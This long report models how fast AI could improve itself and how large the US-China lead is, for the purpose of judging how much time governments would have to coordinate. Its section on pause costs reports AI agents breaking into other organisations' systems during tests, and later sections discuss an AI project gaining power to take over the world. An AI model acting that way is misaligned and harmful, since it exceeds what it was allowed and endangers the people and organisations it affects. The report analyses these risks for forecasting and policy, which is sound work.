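The *AI 2027* model converted r to b with the formula b = 2^(1/r − 1). Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2 gives an initial b of about 0.89, so their typical case accelerates at first. The typical run of the AI Futures model has a b of 1.2 and does not accelerate from taste alone. The comparison is loose because r covers all software research, not only taste. In Thomas Kwa's similar equation for METR, the ratio corresponding to r lies between about 0.1 and 1.2, mostly well below 1. Kwa gives extra researchers less weight relative to computing power than Davidson and Houlden do. His numbers don't refute theirs, because he wrote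 the equation for a period when people still do part of the work and he measured software differently, but they show that reasonable inputs can easily put r below 1.

### How much progress fits into a year

In Forethought's simulations, at least three years of AI progress fit into one year in 57 percent of runs, and at least ten years in 18 percent. Davidson and Houlden round these to 60 and 20 percent and warn readers not to trust the exact numbers. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, from software and computing power combined. Because they assume that software supplied half of that progress, three years of it equals six years of software progress. In 41 percent of runs, three years of progress fit into four months.

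Davidson and Houlden tested two changes to the model. In one, the company has to train new AI systems from scratch as research speeds up, so it uses some of its software gains to make training quicker. This hardly altered the results. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before taking it over completely. The chance of fitting ten years of AI progress into one rose to 32 percent. They attribute the rise to the simulation's earlier starting point, which led them to assume higher returns and more distant limits.

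Three years of progress is about the improvement from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, or from there to OpenAI's o3. That much progress would not necessarily turn systems that match top researchers into superintelligence, but six years' worth might. Davidson and Houlden, drawing on a rough estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, suggest that six years of progress could turn 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts into 30 million that think four times as fast. The gap in ability between the new systems and the top human expert would be about three times the gap between that expert and a median one. The AI Futures Project's threshold for superintelligence is twice that gap, so the new systems would pass it, at least in AI research.

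The chance of fitting six years of progress into one should lie between the 20 percent for ten years and the 60 percent for three. Lifland's 30 percent chance of superintelligence within a year of the automated coder falls in that range, but he starts from a weaker AI, includes growth in computing power and requires superintelligence at almost every cognitive task. A more direct comparison is the chance of a takeoff faster than the median of the *AI 2027* forecast, which is about 20 percent in Davidson and Houlden's model and roughly twice that in the AI Futures model.

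The two groups' agreement would be stronger evidence if they had worked separately. Forethought's estimate of the initial speed-up uses interviews that the *AI 2027* team conducted, and Lifland commented on a draft. Neither group settles how much a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow AI researchers.

### How far software can improve

The least certain input is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden assume that training an AI able to take over AI research would need about 10^28 operations, compared with perhaps 10^24 for a human brain over a lifetime of learning. Matching the brain's efficiency would then mean an improvement of four orders of magnitude, and they allow for two to six. They add another four to ten orders of magnitude for going beyond the brain, from sources such as better teaching material (a 3- to 300-fold gain) and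 a better learning algorithm (3- to 30-fold).

In online comments on the paper, one reader asked why a better learning algorithm should give a 3- to 30-fold gain rather than a 300-fold or 3-million-fold one, since known physics hardly restricts the figure. The reader also worried that growth equations and thousands of words of estimates would make the forecast look better supported than it was. Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code. He agreed that the limits are much more uncertain than the simulation assumes, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

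Davidson thought the paper did contain some evidence about the size of an explosion. Ten years of progress would require efficiency to improve by about ten orders of magnitude, and Epoch had not confidently found gains much above two orders of magnitude at any fixed level of AI performance. He also thought that r could well fall below 1 long before software reached its limits. Another reader pointed out that gains at a fixed level of performance may be a poor guide to how much more capable AI could become on the same computing power. Davidson agreed that this weakened the argument for a low ceiling.

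He also reran the model with room for 16 factors of ten beyond the brain instead of 10. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one barely changed. The chance of fitting ten years into one rose by roughly ten percentage points, and the chance of fitting 15 years into four months rose from almost zero to about 10 percent. The objection therefore has little effect on the 60 percent figure, which depends mainly on the initial speed-up and r. The 20 percent figure, which covers the cases in which rivals would have the least time, is much less secure.

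### What rivals could still control

Most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking chips or on setting thresholds for the computing power used in training. Eth and Davidson warn that rapid software progress would quickly make such thresholds outdated. Inspectors would also have to follow the research inside companies and test models that companies use only internally. Limits on chips would still help if the research experiments need chips. The AI Futures Project added training time to its model partly to estimate how much a takeoff would slow if computing power were cut.

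Governments could also aim for steady growth instead of a halt. Eth and Davidson imagine people adding restrictions when AI progress seems too fast and removing them when it seems too slow, much as governments did with Covid lockdowns. Rivals would find this hard to do together once an explosion was under way. If r were 3 and the first doubling took a month, the fifth would take less than five days.

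## Models in which computing power, experiments and adoption slow takeoff

AI research requires experiments that run on chips. If a company's AI workforce grows a hundredfold while its supply of chips stays the same, the new workers may spend much of their time waiting for results. How much this slows takeoff depends on how well better thinking can make up for fewer experiments. The evidence on that is so poor that the time from human-level AI researchers to superintelligence could be anywhere from a few months to more than a decade. Takeoff may also wait for new chips, which take months or years to produce, and for businesses to change how they work.

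### More researchers, same chips

Economists describe the problem with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any mix of inputs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, applies a standard one to AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power, L is research labour by people and AI, and α is the weight of computing power. The exponent ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, adding labour alone cannot raise the pace of progress above a fixed limit. Davidson sets α to one half and measures K, L and Y relative to today, so all three start at 1.

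One estimate for American manufacturing corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If the same value holds for AI research, raising labour L from 1 to 100 while K stays at 1 makes progress only 3.9 times as fast, because 100^(−0.4) is 0.158, the average of 1 and 0.158 is 0.579, and 0.579^(−2.5) is 3.9. Another tenfold increase in labour raises the figure to 4.9.

| ρ | Speed-up from 100 times the labour | Highest possible speed-up | Time needed for six years of AI progress |
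|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 | 6 years |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 3 years |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 32 | 2 years |
| 0 | 10 | No limit | 1 year 2 months |

On Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, the gap between AI that matches top researchers and superintelligence might be six years of AI progress, which equals 12 years of software progress. The times in the last column are those 12 years divided by the speed-up. They don't account for new ideas getting harder to find, which would lengthen them, or for any further growth in labour, which would shorten most of them.

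### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily computing power can replace researchers in AI research. They used 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If chips can easily replace researchers, companies should have responded by using far more computing power per employee, and they did. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 2.58. Since σ = 1/(1 − ρ), a σ above 1 means there is no maximum speed.

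Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Such experiments became more expensive as training runs grew, even though computing power became cheaper. On this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

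The two results imply very different windows. With equal weights in Davidson's formula, a σ of 2.58 turns a hundredfold increase in labour into a 35-fold speed-up, and six years' worth of AI progress takes about four months. If σ is zero, the extra labour produces no speed-up, and the same progress takes 12 years unless the company gets more chips.

Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the company's training computing, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments used 90 percent of research and development computing and final training runs used 10 percent. A wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio stayed constant,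 but if it changed over the years, the estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong, because that estimate treats the number of experiments a company could run as fixed.

### Whether better thinking can replace experiments

Davidson thinks ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, while estimates from the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15. The economic estimates usually come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas a software intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. The median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

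Davidson also finds the low maximum speeds hard to believe. At a ρ of −0.4, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress less than sixfold compared with today. He thinks they could do better by designing cleverer experiments, running them at smaller scale and stopping the failures early. He reached this judgement partly by talking to AI researchers, and a sceptic could accept the low maximum speeds instead.

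More efficient software lets a company run more experiments on the same chips, which weakens the bottleneck further. But this doesn't help if only experiments near the size of the largest training runs are informative. Davidson answers that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell. If he is right about that, a σ near zero is very unlikely.

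Small experiments may miss some important algorithmic improvements. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports University of Chicago research finding that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar evidence that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. They also suggest that this gap may have arisen because developers expected ever more computing power and looked for algorithms that would exploit it. If so, AI systems confined to a fixed stock of chips might search for different ones.

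Davidson cautiously gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute will grow by five orders of magnitude, or about five years of recent progress, in under a year without more chips. That is compatible with Forethought's roughly 60 percent chance of three years of progress within one year. Davidson expects a ρ in his preferred range to make little difference early in an explosion. But in his formula, a thousandfold increase in labour gives a 10-fold speed-up when ρ is −0.2 and a 32-fold speed-up when ρ is 0, which is already a large difference for anyone trying to negotiate in the meantime.

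Better data could narrow this range. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. A company could randomly assign teams different amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues also propose a cheaper method, asking managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Some modellers set the problem aside. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) excludes the conditions under which a shortage of computing power for training or experiments would prevent an explosion.

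### Better chips and more chip factories

If software research stalls for lack of chips, AI could still help to make more of them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two feedback loops through which this would happen. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the better chips then run better AI. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots also build and run the factories, and do the mining and transport that supply them.

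| Loop | Main delays | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new AI | 50 percent | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Months to fit new technology into factories, then many months to print the chips | 65 percent | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80 percent | 5 orders of magnitude |

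Davidson and colleagues very roughly estimate, ignoring regulation and conflict, that software and chip technology together have a 75 percent chance of accelerating, and that all three feedback loops together have a 90 percent chance. So the slowest kind of takeoff is also the one they consider most likely to accelerate eventually. Robots that can build everything they need, including more robots, can double their output by doubling their number, and any design improvement then makes the next doubling faster.

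Delays limit how soon AI progress can feed back into faster AI progress. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows mathematically that growth can't shoot up to infinity unless the time per feedback cycle rapidly approaches zero. Davidson and colleagues estimate from growth in Nvidia's revenue that producing as many chips as already exist would take about 12 months. A company could get enough chips for its largest training runs sooner by moving them from other uses. The 12-month figure may also be out of date, since Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months.

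Davidson and colleagues sketch three scenarios, each with a different window:

- In the gradual one, software and chip design can't sustain acceleration without new factories. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up later, so rivals would probably have years to negotiate.
- In the bumpy one, software improves very quickly by about three orders of magnitude, or three years of recent progress, and then slows down until better chips and new factories arrive. Negotiators would have little time during the burst but might get several years afterwards.
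- In the rapid one, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months. The resulting AI also shortens the delays in making chips, so there is no noticeable pause.

People who expect a fast takeoff usually answer, as in the rapid scenario, that today's lead times come from human engineers and construction crews. Davidson and colleagues take the possibility of much shorter lead times seriously. They point out that fruit flies, brains included, can double their numbers in about a day, though they acknowledge that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software and that flexible chips might take longer to make. They still consider a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because training alone takes months.

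Takeoff through chips would also involve more countries. A software explosion could happen inside one American company, but better chips depend on suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A rapid expansion of factories would probably involve China and the Gulf states as well. More governments would have some means of slowing takeoff, and an agreement would need to include more governments.

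### Why the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet

Cunningham and colleagues, a team of nine economists, estimated whether AI could already keep accelerating its own progress if staff and computing power stopped growing. They express the condition for this self-sustaining acceleration as a product:

return to research × research gain per unit of AI capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

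The return to research is the ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the team sets it at 1. They estimate the capability gain from better algorithms at about 6.5, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise with training compute. This means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

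Nobody has directly measured the research gain per unit of capability, so the team calculated the minimum needed to keep up the pace. It is 1/6.5, or about 15 percent more research effort for each point on the index. At that rate, the 4.5 points from a doubling of efficiency would double research effort, which is just enough.

The actual gain appears to be smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is a compound gain of 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A gain in engineers' productivity also overstates the gain in research effort, which depends on computing power as well.

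However, reasonable changes to the inputs can reverse the result. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency is a 2024 estimate, and the team also lists a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth a year. Using the 2026 figure and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, below the estimated 9 percent. But research inputs have probably grown faster as well, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding AI grew a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic's staff more recently reported a twelvefold productivity gain, which would be almost 16 percent per point over the same 16 points, although their newer model probably scores higher.

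The gain per point is probably also rising. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64 percent of comparisons, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), by two members of METR's team, calls its calibration "very loose" and says a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. Its finding is also compatible with METR's conclusion that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, because AI can speed up research considerably while still relying on a growing supply of chips and people.

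Even if AI passes the threshold, acceleration may not last. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's share to zero, training would still need half the original computing power, and AI could reduce it no further. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary growth spurts of this kind because AI is better at some parts of research than others, and is especially good at parts where results are easy to check.

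METR observed something similar when AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 on improving a version that people had already optimised heavily. METR's very uncertain estimate is that the work behind each 1 percent gain by human contributors cost about $2,500. The agents found some cheap improvements, but Cunningham and colleagues report that their performance levelled off after a few thousand dollars.

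The calculation doesn't estimate how long the window lasts. An agreement that stopped the growth of computing power and research staff would eventually slow AI progress as long as the loop is below the threshold, but it might not once the loop is above it. Outsiders could easily miss the loop crossing the threshold, because AI companies publish almost nothing about how much of their research budget they spend on running AI.

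### Takeoff in the wider economy

*GATE* (2025), a simulation by Epoch AI, links AI development to the rest of the economy. Its three parts model how computing power produces better AI, how AI automates work, and how investment and innovation raise output when expanding quickly is costly. Users can adjust the assumptions in an online version to see how the timing of automation and growth changes.

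GATE is much less informative about the period after full automation, when the window would probably close. It projects economic quantities such as investment and output, and a high growth rate in a fully automated economy wouldn't show how far AI had surpassed human researchers or whether rivals could still reach a meaningful agreement. GATE can help estimate how quickly countries come under economic pressure, but not when the window closes.

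Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes an earlier model by Davidson, also based on computing power. In that model, AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. If the window for coordination opened at 20 percent, it would last about four years.

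In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) reached a similar length for the window by a more general argument. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so he expected slightly worse AI to come before superintelligence. That weaker AI would already transform the economy and give its owners almost as much military capability as the stronger AI would. Superintelligence would then arrive in a world that was already changing very fast. His test for a slow takeoff is whether the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any single year. If it does, governments would have several years of unmistakable warning, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year.

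Advocates of fast takeoff expect the decisive breakthrough to happen within a small group, which could keep its best system to itself and have little effect on economic output beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for this view in a long debate with Christiano. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano himself gave fast takeoff about a one in three chance. The world economy has not come close to doubling in four years, so by his measure takeoff hasn't begun, and AI progress so far can't confirm his forecast. Even his gradual takeoff would leave enough time for a treaty only if governments started negotiating early.

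### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* they compare it with earlier technologies, which spread slowly and unevenly. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use them, and organisations then change their procedures, business models and rules to take full advantage. One of their examples is electrification, where factories had to reorganise before they gained much from electric power.

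According to slides by Narayanan, about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by less than one percentage point. He also argues that slow adoption holds back the technology itself, because AI has already learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing. He says self-driving cars took decades for this reason.

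If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the window lasts for decades, and governments can revise their agreements as they learn what AI does. The window might never close through domination, since Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become powerful enough to escape human control. Slow adoption could still produce lock-in if countries gradually became too dependent on AI to give it up.

The disagreement with fast-takeoff forecasters is mostly about where AI improves. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that in *AI 2027* a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, while in Narayanan and Kapoor's account progress depends on constant exchange between research and everyday use. A company that automates its own research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or law firms to reorganise. OpenAI's hundredfold shift towards coding AI in six months shows how quickly a developer can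 adopt its own products. Self-driving cars may be a poor guide to this work, where a failed experiment uses some computing time and endangers nobody, but they are a better guide to skills that AI can only learn from the outside world.

Slow adoption could still hold laboratories back if they need ever more chips, because they would have less revenue to pay for them. Cunningham and colleagues note that even minor obstacles to using AI would reduce revenue growth, leaving less money for expansion. Public opposition can also block expansion directly. In the first three months of 2026, local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects.

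## How large a lead is, how fast it leaks and what a pause costs

The best Chinese AI models perform about as well as the best American ones did roughly seven months earlier. Leads between American companies are shorter, often only weeks. At today's pace of research, a seven-month lead is probably too short for the leader to dominate anyone. But if AI makes research ten times as fast, a lead of a few months could amount to years of ordinary progress, unless followers copy the leader quickly enough to keep the gap small. A leader can also use up its lead by slowing down. On a simple calculation, if the United States stopped AI development completely, China would catch up in seven months to a little over a year.

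### Measured leads in 2026

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. From February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026, the top place changed hands 17 times, and the median stay was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Some of the score differences were tiny. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, with uncertainty ranges that overlap almost completely. The index also mostly covers released models, so a company with a much better unreleased model could be further ahead than it appears from the ranking.

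Other comparisons measure how long ago the leaders reached the followers' present level. Epoch AI did this for open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and for Chinese models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open models on hacking and related skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate for cyber skills. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

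| Follower and leader | Source | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, overall, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Open and closed models, cyber tasks, mid-2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Open and closed models, cyber tasks, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese and American models, overall, since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | CAISI | 8 months |

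AISI had measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open models seemed to be catching up. Epoch's October estimate is at the top of AISI's newer range, which makes that less certain. AISI also cautioned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber skill that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Converting a capability gap into months is imprecise. Epoch's four-month lag for open models corresponds to eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* also distinguishes two kinds of lag. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader was at the follower's level, and the forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's level. Published figures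 are usually backward-looking, but a leader considering a pause needs the forward-looking gap, which depends on future chips, talent and help from AI.

### Whether China has caught up

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best American models in one set of coding tests. The tests were run by Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. A widely repeated figure from Stanford's AI Index, a 2.7 percent gap between the best American and Chinese models, also comes from Arena scores. The Next Web (2026) gives those scores as 1,503 for the American model and 1,464 for the Chinese one. A percentage gap between such scores means little, because the scale has no natural zero. On the usual Elo formula, a 39-point difference means people would prefer the American model in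 about 56 percent of comparisons. Preferences can be that close even when one model is far better at hard tasks that few people ask about.

The gap was wider on harder tests. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes asked models to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the strongest American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models. The institutes did not estimate the gap in months, but Chris McGuire put it at about six in a discussion published by CFR, an American foreign policy think tank.

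The choice of tests can change the estimated lead by half a year. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI, which chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that weren't public, found a gap of eight months. CAISI has an interest in American AI looking strong, but its method is harder to game.

Late in 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the gap between American and Chinese AI at six and a half months. In November, Ahmed wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that it could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

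### The lead in chips

The American lead in chips is much larger. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. The AI Futures Project, working with a fivefold advantage, explained that the lead in time might be only three to six months because many American companies share the chips. Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced computing power and OpenAI 5 to 10 percent, while DeepSeek had barely 1 percent. The Chinese government could therefore catch up without importing more chips if it concentrated the country's existing ones in one project.

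Copying could also explain why Chinese models stay a few months behind. The America First Policy Institute, which campaigns for tougher policy, argues in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* that the lag is so steady that the models must depend on a regular cycle of distillation and release. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) offers a simpler possible cause. In it, Anson Ho suggests that the capability gap has stayed about the same because the gap in computing power has too. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) attributes to IFP an estimate that the American chip advantage would produce a lead of about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation cuts this lead roughly in half. Heffernan's account is secondhand, and the estimate depends on how one converts computing power into months.

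Chips could matter more once AI does most of the research, because a company with more chips can run more AI researchers. Ho expects this to become important within a few years and thinks it could widen the capability gap even if the ratio of chips stays the same.

### How a lead of months becomes years of progress

The same lead in months becomes a much larger lead in capability when AI speeds up research. Suppose two rivals are four months apart and AI makes research ten times faster for both. If the follower stays four months behind, the leader is then ahead by 40 months of progress at the old pace, a little less than the improvement from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT.

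The gap grows further if only the leader speeds up, and it shrinks as followers copy. A simple equation combines these effects, with the gap in years of ordinary progress:

yearly change in gap = leader's pace − follower's pace − leak rate × gap

The follower's pace here covers only its own research. The leak rate is the share of the gap that followers close each year by copying, theft, hiring and published work. It can exceed 1 because the gap keeps shrinking during the year, much as a debt can accrue interest monthly. When copying removes as much as faster research adds, the gap stops changing:

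settled gap = (leader's pace − follower's pace) / leak rate

The table below gives results for three leak rates, assuming the leader makes ten years of ordinary progress each year and the follower makes two. The one-year column starts from a gap of seven months.

| Leak rate | Time for copying alone to halve the gap | Gap after one year | Settled gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 6.6 years | 16 years |
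| 1.7 | 5 months | 4 years | 4.7 years |
| 8 | 1 month | 1 year | 1 year |

The middle row is roughly the fastest leak rate that fits the gap between the United States and China today. If Chinese companies only copied, they would need a leak rate of about 1.7 to stay seven months behind a leader moving at the ordinary pace. Any progress they make themselves implies a lower rate. So unless copying speeds up, a leader at ten times the ordinary pace could be at least four years of ordinary progress ahead within a year. In a short takeoff, the difference between a leak rate of 0.5 and one of 1.7 matters less than the settled gaps suggest, because the gap doesn't have time to settle.

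In the equation, copying is a smooth process that works on a gap of any size. Real followers may lack the chips to use what they copy, or they may get everything at once by stealing a finished model.

### What followers can copy

Followers can rebuild a method once they know it works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But Ho points out that even a company that instantly understood a rival's method would need perhaps three months to train a new model. A leader working at ten times the ordinary pace would make two and a half years of ordinary progress in that time. At a leak rate of 8, followers copy progress after a month and a half on average, which would require quicker training or stolen models.

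Distillation probably helps followers most. Ho estimates very tentatively that it lets a company reach similar abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. It doesn't take much data, since about 4 billion tokens (pieces of text) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. However, small models can't absorb everything a large one knows, and companies still need to run their own trial-and-error training to get strong reasoning. The leader can also reduce leakage by no longer selling its best models, but it would lose revenue.

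Chinese companies obtain foreign computing power as well as model outputs. The think tank report *Adversarial Distillation* (CNAS, 2026) describes smuggled chips and remote access to hardware abroad. The White House accused Moonshot of using banned American chips in Thailand and data it had taken from American companies to train Kimi K3. According to Heffernan, China's embassy called such accusations entirely unfounded.

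Hiring seems to leak less knowledge than people fear. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. But a single returning researcher could take an important idea home. Knowledge also flows from followers to leaders, especially when followers publish their models.

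### Kokotajlo's argument for dominance after a gradual takeoff

People debated whether a modest lead could grow into dominance before the current measurements existed. Paul Christiano expected takeoff to resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster, and many people inferred that no single project could get far enough ahead to dominate. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's picture but saw at least a 30 percent chance that one AI project would gain the ability to take over the world.

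He began with military history, where the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. He thought a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have conquered the world. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give the same advantage, and leads of that length are common in technology.

Kokotajlo then explained how a project could keep such a lead while the rest of the world combined innovated faster. In his model, every project can use all public discoveries, but the leader also has the largest store of secret ones, so it discovers slightly more than its closest rival and adds more to its store. He argued that leaks and spying would not speed up tenfold, because they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its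 industrial methods secret, but a whole economy leaks more easily than one AI company. An AI company could also live on investors' money for years without selling its best ideas.

In his example, the leading project starts a year ahead and loses half of that lead to leaks. He equated the remaining six months with 15 to 150 years of Industrial Revolution progress. But if progress is 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, six months is equivalent to 5 to 50 years. The lead would meet his 30-year standard only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

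### The flaw he found

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo withdrew his argument that a project could probably keep its lead, because he had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in years. When everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

He compared the rivals to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This represents the case where every project keeps all its discoveries secret. If 90 percent of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind behind both cars, which stands for public research, the distance between them grows only slightly and the time between them shrinks greatly.

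If a leader is three years ahead when public research makes everyone ten times as fast, its secret ideas are still worth three years of progress at the old pace, but a follower can now cover that distance in less than four months. In the leakage equation, public research adds the same amount to the leader's pace and the follower's, so the difference between their paces does not change.

Kokotajlo concluded that if many projects share in the progress, a strong automatic effect works against dominance. But he thought one company that did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of an advantage to dominate. He also still considered dominance more likely this time than during earlier accelerations, because leaks might not keep up with AI. By then he cared more about the point of no return than about dominance.

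His correction leaves open a factual question, which is who benefits when AI speeds up research. A model on public sale speeds up the leader's rivals too, like the wind in the analogy, while a model used only internally speeds up just the company that has it. Both happened in 2026, but as models get better at research, companies have more reason to keep the best ones for their own.

### What a pause costs

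OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up some of their lead in 2026, after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. On 31 August Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and set no end date, according to the Associated Press.

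A company that stops all research for two weeks loses at most about two weeks of its lead. That is roughly a fifteenth of the United States' seven-month lead over China, but more than a quarter of the seven weeks that a model typically spends at the top of Epoch's index. A company that pauses would therefore fall behind domestic competitors much sooner than it would fall behind Chinese ones. The August pauses probably set the two companies back by less than two weeks, since both kept doing other research.

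In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an extra year or two. But he also argued, in a passage that Qian quotes, that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them. With a lead of about seven months, an extra year would be too long. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* reported in October 2026 that neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed willing to slow down.

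### Whether followers slow down when the leader does

Amodei's limit is too strict if, as Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox, slowing American progress would slow China's too. We can use the leakage equation to test how much this helps. Suppose the gap is steady at seven months and American companies stop all research. Chinese companies continue at their own pace and keep copying American work, but have less left to copy as they catch up.

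| China's own pace, as a share of today's American pace | Time until China catches up |
|---|---|
| 100 percent (no copying needed) | 7 months |
| 80 percent | 8 months |
| 50 percent | 10 months |
| 20 percent | 14 months |

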